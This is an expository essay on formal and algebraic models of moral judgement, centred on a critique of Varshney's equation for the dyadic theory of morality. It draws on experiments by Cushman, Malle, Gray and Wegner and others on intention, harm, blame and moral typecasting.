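# Formal and algebraic models of moral judgement

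## What a formal model of moral judgement is

A formal model of moral judgement uses equations, causal diagrams or logical rules to describe how people get from what they know about an act to a verdict on it. Psychologists use such models to explain people's verdicts, and computer scientists are interested in them because a program can evaluate an equation. Most theories of moral judgement, though, are written only in ordinary prose, and anyone who turns one into symbols has to make choices that the theorist could leave open.

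A plausible verbal theory holds that an act is wrong to the extent that one person intentionally hurts another. The theory leaves out details needed to judge, for example, a driver who glances at a phone, drifts towards the kerb and knocks a cyclist off her bicycle, breaking her wrist. Carelessness might count as a weak form of intention or as no intention at all, and "hurts" might refer to the injury that happened or to the injury that was likely. The theory also doesn't specify how to judge cases in which intention is high and injury is low.

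Suppose observers rate intention and injury from 1 to 7. A careless driver who grazes a cyclist might get a 3 for intention and a 2 for injury, while a driver who swerves at a cyclist on purpose and misses gets a 7 and a 1. The malicious driver comes out worse whether the ratings are added (8 to 5) or multiplied (7 to 6). If the same scale is renumbered from 0 to 6, the malicious driver still has the higher sum, by 6 to 3, but the products become 0 and 2, so the careless driver comes out worse even though neither driver's behaviour has changed. Multiplying therefore requires a scale on which zero means none of the quantity, while adding does not. The phrase "to the extent that" doesn't specify which of the two rules applies.

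### One accident, four judgements

The formula also needs an output, and "moral judgement" can refer to several different ones. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two men who drink at the same bar and then skid on the same icy roads. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine in Massachusetts. Peter hits and kills a young girl, and faces two and a half to fifteen years in prison. The two men seem to have behaved equally wrongly, yet neither man's punishment seems right for the other.

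Cushman wrote short stories that independently varied whether an agent believed she would cause harm, whether she wanted to, and whether she did. In one setting, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding, and the heat either burns her partner's hand or does not. There were eight settings, each with all eight combinations of these factors, making 64 stories, and 160 people answered each question about them on a seven-point scale. Cushman then calculated how much of the variation in the average ratings each factor explained.

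| Judgement | Belief that harm will follow | Desire for harm | Harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the behaviour | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility of the behaviour | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame the agent deserves | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment the agent deserves | 38% | 30% | 20% |

A formula that leaves out the outcome would predict judgements of wrongness almost as well as one that includes it, but it would miss about a fifth of the variation in blame and punishment. The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern because they depend on how sharp the contrasts in the stories were. If the stories had contrasted a scratch with a death, the figures in the last column would presumably have been larger.

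In a further experiment, someone was always hurt, but Jenny did not always cause the injury. In one version, her partner lets go of the metal in time, then picks up a different hot piece and is burned by it. Whether Jenny caused the harm now explained 56% of the variation in blame but only 6% of the variation in wrongness. Oddly, people blamed a would-be attacker less when the victim was hurt by something else than when no harm occurred. In *Moral judgment as information processing*, Guglielmo (2015) takes this result as a reason to treat the occurrence of harm and the agent's part in causing it as separate inputs, although Cushman's own diagram combines them.

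The judgements differ partly in what they are about. According to *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), permissibility typically concerns an act that nobody has yet performed, while wrongness typically concerns an intentional act that somebody has performed. Blame is directed at a person, for an act or an unintended outcome, and draws on the most information, including whether the person could and should have prevented what happened. English usage fits this division. Malle found no instance of the phrase "how wrong was what happened" in a billion-word corpus of American English. In the same corpus, "bad" occurs 216 times as often in graded phrases such as "pretty bad" as in categorical ones, while the ratio of graded to categorical uses for "permissible" and similar words is between 0.2 and 1.5. People mostly treat permissibility as yes or no, so a model that outputs a number between 0 and 1 may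 not represent the judgement they make.

A modeller cannot derive one moral judgement by negating another. Malle reports a study of the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. When asked before the person had acted, 65% of participants called switching permissible. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35% of those who learned that the person had switched should have called it wrong, but 49% did.

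Researchers still dispute how distinct these judgements are. Malle himself lists experiments in which ratings of "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy" were nearly alike, and suspects that the rating scales and after-the-fact questions made them more similar. Kneer and Machery (2018), in *No luck for moral luck*, found that when separate groups judged a lucky and an unlucky agent, the outcome affected all four judgements because people thought the unlucky agent had been more negligent. They also found that punishment depended more on outcomes than blame did, and doubt that a single process drives both. Nobes et al. (2023) also trace most of the outcome's effect on blame and wrongness to perceived negligence. For accidents, their participants usually reserved heavy punishment for agents whose negligence led to a bad outcome.

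These findings suggest that the broken wrist raises blame for the distracted driver largely by making the glance at the phone look more reckless. They also affect the choice of formula, because requiring both negligence and a bad outcome is like multiplying the two, whereas the factors in Cushman's first experiments acted almost independently, like terms in a sum. His stories varied belief and desire but left out care, so the results need not conflict. Still, a formula fitted to one set of stories could fail on the other.

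The weights also vary with how distracted people are and whom they are judging. In their review *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) agree that wrongness follows mental states, while blame and punishment also follow outcomes. They add that people distracted by a second task can still tell an accident from a deliberate harm, but condemn the accident more harshly than they otherwise would. People are also more lenient towards friends and relatives than towards strangers for the same act. A formula with fixed weights therefore describes how undistracted people judge strangers.

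### The dyadic theory in words

The social psychologist Kurt Gray and his collaborators developed the theory of dyadic morality, which offers a single template for all moral judgement. It holds that people condemn an act in proportion to how far it violates a norm, how much negative feeling it arouses and how harmful it seems. Violating a norm is not enough to make an act seem immoral, since even a spelling mistake violates a norm. A violation that also arouses negative feeling may still not seem immoral. A man who spits in his own soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts people nearby, but few would put him in the same category as a thief. On Gray's account, perceived harm distinguishes immoral acts from these other violations.

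"Harm" here means damage that an intentional agent causes to a vulnerable patient. The agent, who is seen as acting, must seem able to plan and intend (*agency*), and the patient, who is seen as affected, must seem able to feel and suffer (*experience*). A branch that falls on the cyclist damages her but does no harm in this sense, because it has no mind. A driver who aims at her does harm in the clearest sense. The driver with the phone falls somewhere between, which is why the theory treats harm as a continuum and predicts that perceived wrongness increases with it.

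The theory also treats harm as something people perceive, usually quickly and intuitively. Two people who disagree about whether a turkey suffers in a cage will disagree about the harm in factory farming, and hence about its wrongness, while applying the same template. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Varshney, 2026, IBM Research) states the strict form of this claim, that people perceive different inputs and perform the same computation on them. The distraction experiments that Kupfer and colleagues review are a problem for the strict form, because in them the perception of intent seems to stay the same while the verdict changes.

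Acts that seem harmful come to seem wrong, and vice versa, so a community can persuade itself to condemn an act more and more strongly. Gray and his collaborators call this the dyadic loop. They infer from it that people rarely condemn an act they sincerely regard as harmless, but other psychologists dispute this.

### Three notations

The simplest notation is a numerical *integration rule*, a function that turns separate pieces of information into one judgement. With A for the agent's perceived intentionality, S for the suffering observed and W for wrongness, two rival rules are:

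W = (a × A) + (s × S)

W = A × S

The weights a and s in the sum show how much each input counts. Varshney's version of the dyadic theory multiplies intentionality, vulnerability and causality. It has no separate variables for norm violation or negative feeling, two of the three elements in the verbal theory, which are either omitted or included in a general multiplier.

An integration rule takes its inputs as given. A *structural causal model* also represents how they came about. It consists of background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and further variables, each with an equation that fixes its value from the others. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the trolley problem two such equations. In words, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", they are:

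five die = 1 − lever pulled

one dies = lever pulled

An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value, keeps every other equation the same, and recomputes the other variables. If "lever pulled" is set to 1, the five live and the one dies.

A *counterfactual* asks what would have happened in a particular case that has already turned out some other way. For the driver, one equation is enough:

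collision = cyclist in the lane × max(driver on phone, brakes failed)

Here "max" means the larger of the two values, so either fault causes a collision if the cyclist is there. Suppose the driver was on the phone and hit her. The modeller first fixes the background facts, which are that the cyclist was in the lane and the brakes were sound. Then the modeller sets "driver on phone" to 0 and recomputes. The result is 0, meaning no collision, so the driver's phone use made the difference. If the brakes had failed too, the same calculation would return 1, meaning the driver would have hit her anyway. No weighted sum of intention and injury can tell these cases apart, because the driver's state of mind and the cyclist's broken wrist are the same in both. Cushman's experiment with the second piece of hot metal suggests that people consider who or what caused the harm when they assign blame.

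*Logical rules* suit judgements that come out as yes or no. A toy pair for acts at the wheel might run:

forbidden(act) if endangers others(act) and avoidable(act)

permissible(act) if not forbidden(act)

These rules forbid glancing at the phone whether or not a cyclist is in the lane, so the verdict is available before anyone sets off. The second line follows deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, in treating "permissible" and "not forbidden" as equivalent. Malle points to survey research on question wording in which ordinary respondents do not treat them as equivalent. A modeller has to choose between keeping the equivalence and describing how these respondents judge.

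### What the notation buys

The most immediate benefit of a formula is that it can be shown to be wrong. Guglielmo reviews several theories, including Alicke's culpable control model of blame, which holds that a quick emotional reaction to an event affects blame both directly and indirectly, by influencing what people believe about the agent's causal role and state of mind. Alicke had not published a full diagram of the model, and when Guglielmo drew one from the text, every element had an arrow to every other. Statisticians call such a model saturated, meaning that it can fit any pattern of correlations, so no pattern counts against it. To make the model testable, Guglielmo treated the direct effect of the reaction on blame as its distinctive claim. He then examined four studies that used a scenario in which a man kills an intruder who turns out to be either a dangerous criminal or his daughter's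 boyfriend. The indirect effect, through perceived negligence, was significant in all four studies, with an average correlation of 0.42, but the direct effect was significant in only one, with an average of 0.17.

Writing the dyadic loop as equations exposes another gap in the verbal theory, which doesn't specify how strongly judged wrongness feeds back into perceived harm. Let wrongness equal perceived harm, and let perceived harm equal some starting amount h plus a fraction c of the wrongness judged so far. With c at one half, repeated rounds settle at twice h. With c at 1, every round adds another h, and condemnation climbs until it hits the top of the scale. The verbal theory is therefore compatible with both a mild exaggeration and a moral panic. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* notes that if no variable in a causal model feeds back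 into itself, the background facts fix a unique value for every other variable. The dyadic loop loses that guarantee because wrongness and perceived harm depend on each other.

Varshney wrote the equations so that wrongness could be computed. A language model could read a description of an event, identify the agent and the patient, and estimate the quantities. An explicit formula would then return the same wrongness for the same inputs every time. He acknowledges that this has no bearing on whether the theory is true, and he neither defends it against its competitors nor offers evidence that it describes real judgements. An exact formula can still be wrong, and a program that runs it without error shows only that it is computable.

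A *descriptive* model is meant to predict the verdicts people give, while a *normative* one, which Guglielmo calls prescriptive, sets out the verdicts they ought to give. The two need different evidence. Guglielmo discusses a model by the psychologist Kelly Shaver in which an observer assigns blame only after considering and rejecting the offender's excuses and justifications. Shaver meant it as advice, and it has much to recommend it as advice to a jury, but there is no evidence that people always consider the excuses first. Conversely, it would be a mistake to read Cushman's figures as a sentencing guideline. They show that outcomes affect how much punishment people think an offender deserves, but not whether Peter should spend years in prison for bad luck that Hal escaped.

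## The dyadic theory as a set of equations

Varshney starts from a graph with two nodes and one arrow:

A → P

A is the agent, P is the patient, and the arrow, which he labels H, is the harm that one does to the other. In the equations that follow, the letters stand for numbers. A is how intentional the agent seems, P is how vulnerable the patient seems, and H is how clearly the act seems to have caused the harm. S is the suffering that an observer sees, and W is the wrongness that the observer judges. Each variable has its own equation:

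A = f_A(U_A)

P = f_P(U_P)

H = f_H(U_H)

S = f_S(P, H, U_S)

W = f_W(A, S, U_W)

Each f is some function, and each U stands for influences from outside the model, such as the observer's culture. A, P and H depend only on these outside influences. Suffering depends on the patient's vulnerability and the harm, and wrongness depends on intentionality and suffering.

These equations rule out very little until someone fills in the functions. Varshney points out that people don't think it wrong to damage a rock, because a rock cannot feel, and concludes that W must be 0 whenever P is 0. The five equations alone don't guarantee this. If f_W simply added A and S, a man who set out to smash a rock would still get a positive score for wrongness. The guarantee comes from the final formula, which multiplies:

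W = k × (A × P × H)^α

Here k is a weight for the kind of act, and α is an exponent that applies to the whole product. To get from the five equations to this formula, suffering has to equal P × H, wrongness has to equal k × (A × S)^α, and the outside influences on S and W have to be removed. S then drops out of the formula because P × H replaces it.

All three inputs share one exponent, so doubling any of them has the same effect on W. A multiplicative formula could instead give each input its own exponent. Cushman's experiments are a reason to do so, because the agent's beliefs affected judgements of wrongness far more than the outcome did. A formula in which harm counts as much as intention looks more like a model of blame or punishment.

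### The order of computation

Varshney adds three operators to the basic equations. Typecasting makes someone who seems more of an agent seem less of a patient, and vice versa. Completion supplies a missing agent or patient. A "valence-dependent" inference raises perceived intention when the outcome is bad. Most of these operators have to run before the multiplication.

He gives no numerical example, so the numbers in this one are only illustrative. Suppose a driver swerves towards a cyclist to frighten her. She falls, partly because of a pothole, and breaks her wrist. An observer rates everything from 0 to 1 and goes through four steps:

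1. *Infer A from the outcome.* The observer might have put the driver's intentionality at 0.6 before hearing about the broken wrist, and puts it at 0.8 afterwards.
2. *Test A counterfactually.* The observer imagines the driver without the intention and asks whether the cyclist would have been hurt anyway. If so, the event becomes a tragedy, and the observer looks for another agent, such as "the system" or fate. Here she would have stayed upright, so A remains 0.8.
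3. *Apply typecasting.* If the driver had himself been fleeing an attacker, he would seem more like a victim, and A would fall. Nothing of the kind happened here.
4. *Multiply.* With P at 0.9 for the cyclist and H at 0.5 for the swerve's share in her fall, the product is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. The observer then applies α and k.

Varshney calls the final calculation purely deterministic, which is true of the fourth step. In the first step, he writes the inferred A as some function g of the outcome's valence (whether it is good or bad) and the original A. He also writes this step as a Bayesian inference, in which the probability of an intention, given the suffering and the harm, is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the suffering given the intention and the harm. He specifies neither g nor the probabilities, so two programmers could follow his instructions and get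 different values of W from the same story. His list also omits completion, which presumably has to come first because a case with no patient has no P to multiply.

With the operators in place, vulnerability affects suffering, suffering affects inferred intention, and intention affects vulnerability again through typecasting. Like the dyadic loop, this loop need not settle on a single set of values. Performing each step once, in the fixed order, does solve this problem by breaking the loop.

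### What the exponent means

Varshney describes α as a cultural sensitivity. An α below 1 indicates a kind of numbness, and an α above 1 indicates a vigilance in which even minor events provoke high outrage. The driver's case shows that this depends on the rating scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, with the lowest and highest ratings matched to 0 and 1, the same three ratings become 5.8, 6.4 and 4, and their product is about 148. With k = 1, the formula gives:

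| Exponent α | W with ratings from 0 to 1 | W with ratings from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 12.2 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 148 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 22,046 |

Squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, so on the 0 to 1 scale the supposedly vigilant community is the less outraged one. Squaring a number above 1 makes it larger, so the 1 to 7 scale fits the description of α, but the argument about the rock fails on that scale because it has no zero. A scale from 0 to 10 would mostly satisfy both requirements, but Varshney only suggests collecting ratings on a Likert scale, which is a row of numbered options, without specifying the numbers.

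The weight k has the same problem. He takes a k above 1 to mean that an act is especially outrageous, such as breaking a sacred taboo, and a k below 1 to mean that it is ordinary. If the ratings run from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the product becomes a thousand times larger. With α = 1, k must then be a thousandth of its old value to give the same wrongness, so even breaking the most sacred taboo could have a k far below 1.

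Ratios are a safer guide to what the exponent α does. If the product for one act is four times the product for another, the first act comes out twice as wrong when α is 0.5 and sixteen times as wrong when α is 2. A high α therefore describes people who distinguish sharply between grave and minor harms, which is almost the opposite of being outraged by minor events.

Varshney likens his formula to other power laws in psychology. The best known come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who proposed that the strength of a sensation grows as a power of the physical intensity that produces it. In Poulton's *Population norms of top sensory magnitudes and S. S. Stevens' exponents* (1967), the exponents range from 0.33 for the brightness of a patch of light to 3.5 for electric shock. Changing the size of the physical unit doesn't change the exponent. But instruments can measure light and current,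 while every quantity in the moral formula is a person's impression. A 1 to 7 rating scale also moves the zero point, which changes the fitted exponent.

Even with good instruments, exponents may depend as much on the experiment as on the people in it. Across 21 kinds of sensation, Poulton found that exponents tended to be lower where experimenters had used a wider range of stimuli, and that the range accounted for 36% of the variation. He concluded that Stevens's exponents had little predictive value outside the conditions that produced them. If the same holds for moral ratings, a community that rates everything from fare-dodging to murder would appear to have a lower α than one that rates only thefts, even if their attitudes were identical.

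The output needs a unit too. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse* (2026) reports nine experiments in which labelled rating scales could make a humiliating prank look at least as immoral as a war crime involving murder. The absurd result disappeared when people used magnitude estimation, judging acts against an explicit benchmark. The choice of method also nearly reversed the conclusion of a recent study of moral luck (the effect of chance outcomes on moral judgement). If everyone agreed to score a particular bicycle theft as 10, W would have a common unit and a researcher could begin to estimate k and α, although the inputs would still need their own zeros and units.

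### The missing arrow

Varshney defines H as the perceived magnitude of the harm when he introduces the graph, but as the perceived causality in the equations. Describing the driver's case requires both quantities, because the cyclist's wrist is broken and the swerve only partly caused the injury.

If H is causality, the product leaves out the size of the injury. A swerve that bruises the cyclist and one that kills her come out equally wrong, unless the difference enters through k or through the intention that the observer infers. If H is magnitude, the product cannot reflect an observer's belief that the pothole was the main cause.

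Varshney says H and S can also stand for good actions and outcomes, but the final formula makes sense only if harm is zero or more. Suppose a benefit counts as a negative harm, so that a deliberate kindness has a product of −0.36. With α = 0.5, the formula gives the square root of a negative number, which is not a real number. With α = 2, the kindness comes out exactly as wrong as an equally large cruelty.

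A larger difficulty is that the five equations do not connect the agent's intention to the harm. In the opening graph, harm runs from the agent to the patient, but in the equations H depends only on outside influences, and S depends on P, H and more outside influences. An intervention that sets A to 0 therefore makes W 0 in the final formula but does not change H or S. The cyclist would still fall and break her wrist if the driver had no intention to frighten her, even though that intention was his only reason for swerving. This undermines both the inference from suffering to intention in the first step and the counterfactual test in the second, since each relies on a connection between intention and harm.

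The obvious repair is to let H depend on A as well:

H = f_H(A, U_H)

This changes the predictions, because intention now counts twice. Suppose H is proportional to A. If the driver's intentionality drops from 0.8 to 0.4, H drops from 0.5 to 0.25, and the product falls from 0.36 to 0.09. Halving the intention divides the product by four, instead of by two as in the original formula.

The equations may describe how an observer forms impressions rather than how the accident happened, since the outside influences include the observer's culture. This reading would defend the equations as they stand, because someone could form an impression of the driver's intention separately from an impression of what the swerve caused. But setting A to 0 would then mean only that the observer no longer saw any intention, and the equations could not show what would have happened on the road if the driver had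 meant no harm.

### What the equations leave out

Perceived intentionality can refer to a lasting capacity or to what someone meant on one occasion. The dyadic theory uses both, since an agent must be able to plan and must also have intended the act. Varshney proposes to measure A by asking how capable someone is of self-control, planning and intentional thought. A driver who aims at a cyclist and a driver who glances at a phone would get the same score, because both are competent adults, even though only the first meant to hit her.

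The formula also has no variable for norm violation. A boxer who knocks out his opponent acts deliberately and causes damage to someone who can plainly feel it, so A, P and H are all high. Most spectators don't think he has done anything immoral, and the verbal theory can explain this because he has broken no norm of boxing. The formula can only reach the same verdict if the knockout is given a k close to zero. If someone chooses that k because they already know that people accept knockouts, the formula hasn't predicted the spectators' judgement.

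The formula is also hard to reconcile with Varshney's claim that people share the same mental computer and differ only in what they perceive. He lets α vary between cultures, so two people who agree on A, P and H can still disagree about W because they calculate it differently.

Data could settle some of these questions. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula into

log W = log k + α × (log A + log P + log H)

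so for one kind of act, a graph of log W against the sum in brackets should be a straight line with slope α. A curve would count against the power law, and a better fit with separate slopes for A, P and H would count against the shared exponent. Varshney fits the formula to no human judgements and estimates neither k nor α for any population, though he suggests that language models, together with a small amount of human data, might supply the two missing numbers.

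### An earlier use of the dyad

Aliman and Kester (2019) made an earlier attempt to use the dyadic theory in mathematics, and they treat negative feeling, which the formula also lacks, as essential. In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, they wanted to design utility functions for AI systems that respect people's moral intuitions. A utility function gives each possibility a number for how desirable it is. They borrowed the principle from cybernetics, the study of control systems, that a system needs enough different responses to match the variety of problems it faces.

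They imagine an attacker who understands human morality and looks for cases that the function scores wrongly. Suppose two events match on every variable in the function, but people condemn one more because it disgusts them. A function with no variable for feeling must give both events the same score, so the attacker has found a weakness. Varshney's formula is open to the same attack unless k happens to capture the difference.

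The dyadic theory helps Aliman and Kester decide what information a utility function needs. The classical utilitarian version, U(s′), scores only the state s′ that results. A falling branch, a distracted driver and a malicious driver can all leave a cyclist with the same broken wrist, so all three would get the same score. They propose this instead:

U_x(s, a, s′)

The function now scores the whole change from a starting state s to a final state s′ through an action a, as a particular perceiver x sees it. It can include the agent and the act as well as the patient's injury. Each perceiver also has a separate function, so people can disagree because their functions differ as well as because they perceive different things.

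In the full version, the score depends on the perceiver's mental state, including bodily feelings, past experience and surroundings. People would have to score each possible event, perhaps by watching it as a short film, and Aliman and Kester concede that this would not scale. They propose a weighted sum as a practical substitute. Each person assigns weights that add up to 1 to groups of measurable factors, which may concern feelings, the dyad, culture or law, and chooses a curve for each group. One curve might rise steeply and then flatten, like a power law with α below 1, while another steepens. Varshney instead applies one such curve to the whole product.

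The substitute loses some of the dyad's structure. The method puts correlated factors in the same group and independent factors in separate groups. An agent's intention and a patient's vulnerability can vary independently, so they would probably end up in separate groups. In a sum, a high score for one can make up for a zero in the other, so the man who smashes a rock could be in the wrong even though the rock has no vulnerability.

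Varshney writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had previously put the theory's computation into symbols. Aliman and Kester had used the theory's notation seven years earlier, but they did not write an equation for wrongness, and they used its template for a different goal. In their version, the arrow from agent to patient stands for an act that improves the patient's well-being, and the AI system should bring about as many such acts as it can. They proposed judging a utility function by what happens after people adopt it, for example by whether society becomes more satisfied with the AI systems that use it. They left the first experiments to future work.

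## Who is seen as an agent and who as a victim

Two of the three inputs to Varshney's formula, intentionality and vulnerability, are impressions of other minds, which psychologists study as *mind perception*. Observers can disagree about an agent's mind as much as about a caged turkey's. In *The uncensored truth about morality*, Schein, Goranson and Gray (2015) argue that people disagree about whether children who kill should go to adult prisons because they have different views of how well a child can think and act.

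### Measuring perceived minds

The dyadic theory takes its distinction between agency and experience from an online survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. The survey covered thirteen characters, including a fetus, a baby, several adults, a frog, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each respondent chose one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans, or one of six personal judgements, such as which character they liked more. They then compared the characters in pairs, marking on a five-point scale which had more of the capacity. Pairing every character with every other took 78 comparisons. 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

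The researchers averaged the ratings for each character and looked for capacities that varied together. Two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variation. Experience covered eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy, while agency covered seven, including self-control, morality, memory and planning. The characters fell into these groups:

| Characters | Experience | Agency |
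|---|---|---|
| Adult woman, adult man, the respondent | High | High |
| Baby, dog, chimpanzee, frog | Substantial | Low |
| Fetus, man in a persistent vegetative state | Some | Little |
| Robot, God | Little | Substantial |
| Dead woman | Little or none | Little or none |

The two dimensions predicted different moral judgements. When respondents chose which character would deserve more punishment for causing a death, their choices correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. When they chose which character it would be more painful to harm, their choices correlated at 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience.

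These scores are relative, which is a problem for a formula that multiplies them. Gray and colleagues rescaled each dimension to run from 0 to 1, so a score of 0 means that a character scored lowest on this list, not that it has no mind. Adding a rock to the list would have changed the other scores.

The sample was also narrow, with 78% of respondents white and 70% Christian. Those with stronger religious beliefs saw more agency in God and less in the dog and the chimpanzee. Willard and McNamara (2019) note that the picture of God as able to think but hardly able to feel comes from North America, and that too few societies have been compared to show whether others share it.

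*Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (2017) raises a different doubt, that experience and agency may describe how people tell dogs from robots but not how they divide up mental life. The dimensions that best separate God from a frog need not be the ones that separate a driver from a cyclist, since both are human adults.

### The typecasting experiments

In *Moral Typecasting*, Gray and Wegner (2009) proposed the trade-off between seeming an agent and seeming a patient that Varshney later turned into an operator. A theft needs a thief and a victim, who are usually different people. Gray and Wegner argued that observers carry this division over to other situations, so a villain still looks like an agent even when somebody hurts him.

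In the first experiment, 69 people read that Sam pushed a tray of glasses off a table and that a shard cut Roger's leg. Each character was either 5 or 25 years old. People held the adult Sam more responsible than the child Sam, and thought the adult Roger felt less pain than the child Roger. In the second experiment, 60 people read about either an ordinary man or a man with the mental functioning of an eight-year-old. They thought the disabled man was more sensitive to pain and pleasure, and gave him less blame for bad acts and less credit for good ones. Which man they read about explained 25% of the variation in perceived sensitivity and 19% of the variation in perceived agency.

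In a third experiment, participants imagined each of fourteen people stepping on broken glass, including the Dalai Lama, Hitler, a schoolteacher and an orphan. The more blame or praise someone deserved, the less pain participants expected them to feel, with a correlation of −0.67.

None of these results shows that one perception causes the other, because children and orphans differ from adults and tyrants in many ways. Gray and Wegner therefore described two men, Michael and Jeffrey, who differed in only one respect. Participants compared them on a scale from 1 (definitely Michael) to 7 (definitely Jeffrey), so a rating could be at most 3 points from the midpoint.

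| What participants read | Question | Average distance from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Michael is genetically more sensitive to pain, and the two steal a car | Who is more responsible? | 0.41 towards Jeffrey |
| Jeffrey leads a walkout over a plan to scrap green policies, and Michael follows | Who feels more pain from spilt coffee? | 0.84 towards Michael |
| Jeffrey leads the introduction of polluting policies, and Michael assists | Who feels more pain from spilt coffee? | 0.36 towards Michael |
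| Jeffrey gets Michael to leave a restaurant without paying | Who feels more pain from scraped hands? | 0.53 towards Michael |
| Jeffrey gets Michael to book particular flights | Who feels more pain from scraped hands? | 0.09 towards Jeffrey (not significant) |

The first four effects range from about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. The last two rows suggest that taking the lead makes someone seem less sensitive to pain only when the act is a moral one. Another experiment supports this less clearly. Participants thought a murderer was more likely to kill a determined chief executive than to kill a secret psychopath who works in a nursing home, but they may simply have thought a psychopath would be better at dealing with a murderer.

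In one experiment, 83 people divided imaginary pills that cause brief pain or pleasure between pairs of characters. They gave the Dalai Lama and Mother Teresa more pain and less pleasure than a schoolteacher and a radiology technician. One participant said of the Dalai Lama, "With all he's done, I figure he can take the ..."

Gray and Wegner often asked people to compare two characters directly because some effects had been harder to detect otherwise in pilot tests. This matters for a program that uses the formula, because Varshney proposes rating each entity separately, and typecasting may be weaker or absent in ratings collected that way.

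### Later tests

The one large replication concerns the experiment with the broken glass. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated it with 8,002 people:

| Difference between adult and child | Original effect (standard deviations) | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Adult more responsible | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Adult acted more intentionally | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Child feels more pain | 0.85 | 0.62 |

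The result is solid, but it is weak evidence for typecasting. Most people believe that small children are less responsible and more easily hurt, and they could hold both beliefs without one affecting the other. The experiments with Michael and Jeffrey test typecasting's distinctive claim, but FORRT's replication record for *Moral typecasting* lists no replications of them. In *A Registered Replication Report of Moral Typecasting Effect*, Xiao planned to repeat several of the 2009 studies because the originals had too few participants and relied on single questions.

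*Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting* argues that the original experiments don't establish two claims the theory needs: that the roles of agent and victim exclude each other, and that seeing someone in one role causes observers not to see them in the other.

Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016) challenge typecasting more directly in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*. They point out that the typecasting experiments mostly measured agency by asking about blame, responsibility and intention, while the 2007 survey had defined it by capacities such as self-control and planning. In their first study, 60 Americans read about a young man who either mugs people at night, works in a shop, or gives food and shelter to people in need, and rated him on the survey's seven agency capacities. Typecasting predicts that the mugger and the benefactor will both score higher than the shop worker. But in all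 six studies, people credited harmful agents with less agency than neutral or benevolent ones.

The two sets of results can both be right, because someone can intend a harm without having much self-control. But they can't both be used as A in the formula. Varshney's questions about self-control, planning and intentional thought are close to the ones on which the mugger scored low. If the mugger and the shop worker threw the same punch, the mugger would get the lower A, and his punch would be rated less wrong than the shop worker's.

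Evidence about victims is mixed too. *Virtuous victims* (2021) reports 17 experiments, with 9,676 participants in total, in which people often rated the victims of wrongdoing as more virtuous than other people. This is in tension with the finding that patients get less credit for good deeds, but it may not contradict it, since participants didn't predict that victims would behave any better.

### Typecasting as an equation

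Varshney writes typecasting as A ∝ 1/P, so someone who comes to seem twice as vulnerable seems half as intentional. He also defines a community's sensitivity to typecasting as dA/dP, the rate at which A changes as P rises. A high value is supposed to indicate a "hyper-vigilant" community, in which a small increase in vulnerability turns an agent into a victim, and a low value is supposed to indicate a forgiving one. He suggests that high-trust societies, such as the Scandinavian countries, may have lower values.

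The inverse rule doesn't allow this interpretation. Differentiating A = c/P gives

dA/dP = −c/P²

With c set at 0.25, one community would have all of these sensitivities:

| P | A | dA/dP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | −4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The sensitivity is always negative, so "high" can only refer to its size, which also depends on who is being judged. If researchers asked one community about soldiers and another about toddlers, the first would look far more sensitive even if both had the same c.

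What stays constant under the rule is the proportional change. A 1% rise in P lowers A by about 1%, whatever the values of P and c, so communities couldn't differ in this respect either. An exponent would let them:

A = c/P^s

Here s is roughly the percentage by which A falls when P rises by 1%, and it could differ between communities. Published averages allow a rough estimate of s. In the replication by Klein and colleagues, the adult scored 5.41 for responsibility and 4.66 for pain, while the child scored 3.77 and 5.44. A simple inverse (s = 1) would put the child's responsibility at 4.63, and matching the actual 3.77 requires an s of about 2.3. The experiment with the disabled man gives an s of about 0.9. Two people are too few to establish a curve, and the estimates of s would change if the scales started from 0 instead of 1, but the data give no reason to fix s at 1.

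The equation also fails when P is at or near 0. A rock has a P of 0, and dividing by 0 gives no value for A. As P approaches 0, A grows without limit, so a nearly mindless object would seem immensely purposeful.

### One person or two

Varshney's verbal description of typecasting concerns one person who might occupy two roles, such as a villain whose childhood trauma fails to move people or a victim whom people excuse for doing harm under duress. In his equations, though, A belongs to the agent and P to the patient, and his diagram joins these two variables with an edge for typecasting.

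If the constraint applies to that pair, A × P always equals c. Replacing A × P with c in the formula for wrongness gives

W = k × (c × H)^α

Neither mind now affects the verdict. In Schein and colleagues' illustration of the dyadic theory, people are most outraged when a powerful thinker harms a helpless victim, as when a chief executive kicks a baby, and least outraged when a baby bites a chief executive. But with the same k and H, the two acts come out equally wrong. The argument about the rock also fails, because A rises to offset any fall in P, so W never approaches 0.

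An experiment by Gray and Wegner suggests that a person looks more like an agent when their companion is vulnerable. They told 76 people about David, a science teacher who shares a train cabin with either a scared orphan or a decorated Red Cross pilot when terrorists board the train. Participants rated David's part in a later revolt at 2.46 out of 4 when he was with the orphan and 2.07 when he was with the pilot. They also thought he could withstand more torture when he was with the orphan. If the inverse rule applied across the pair, the orphan would have made David look less like an agent.

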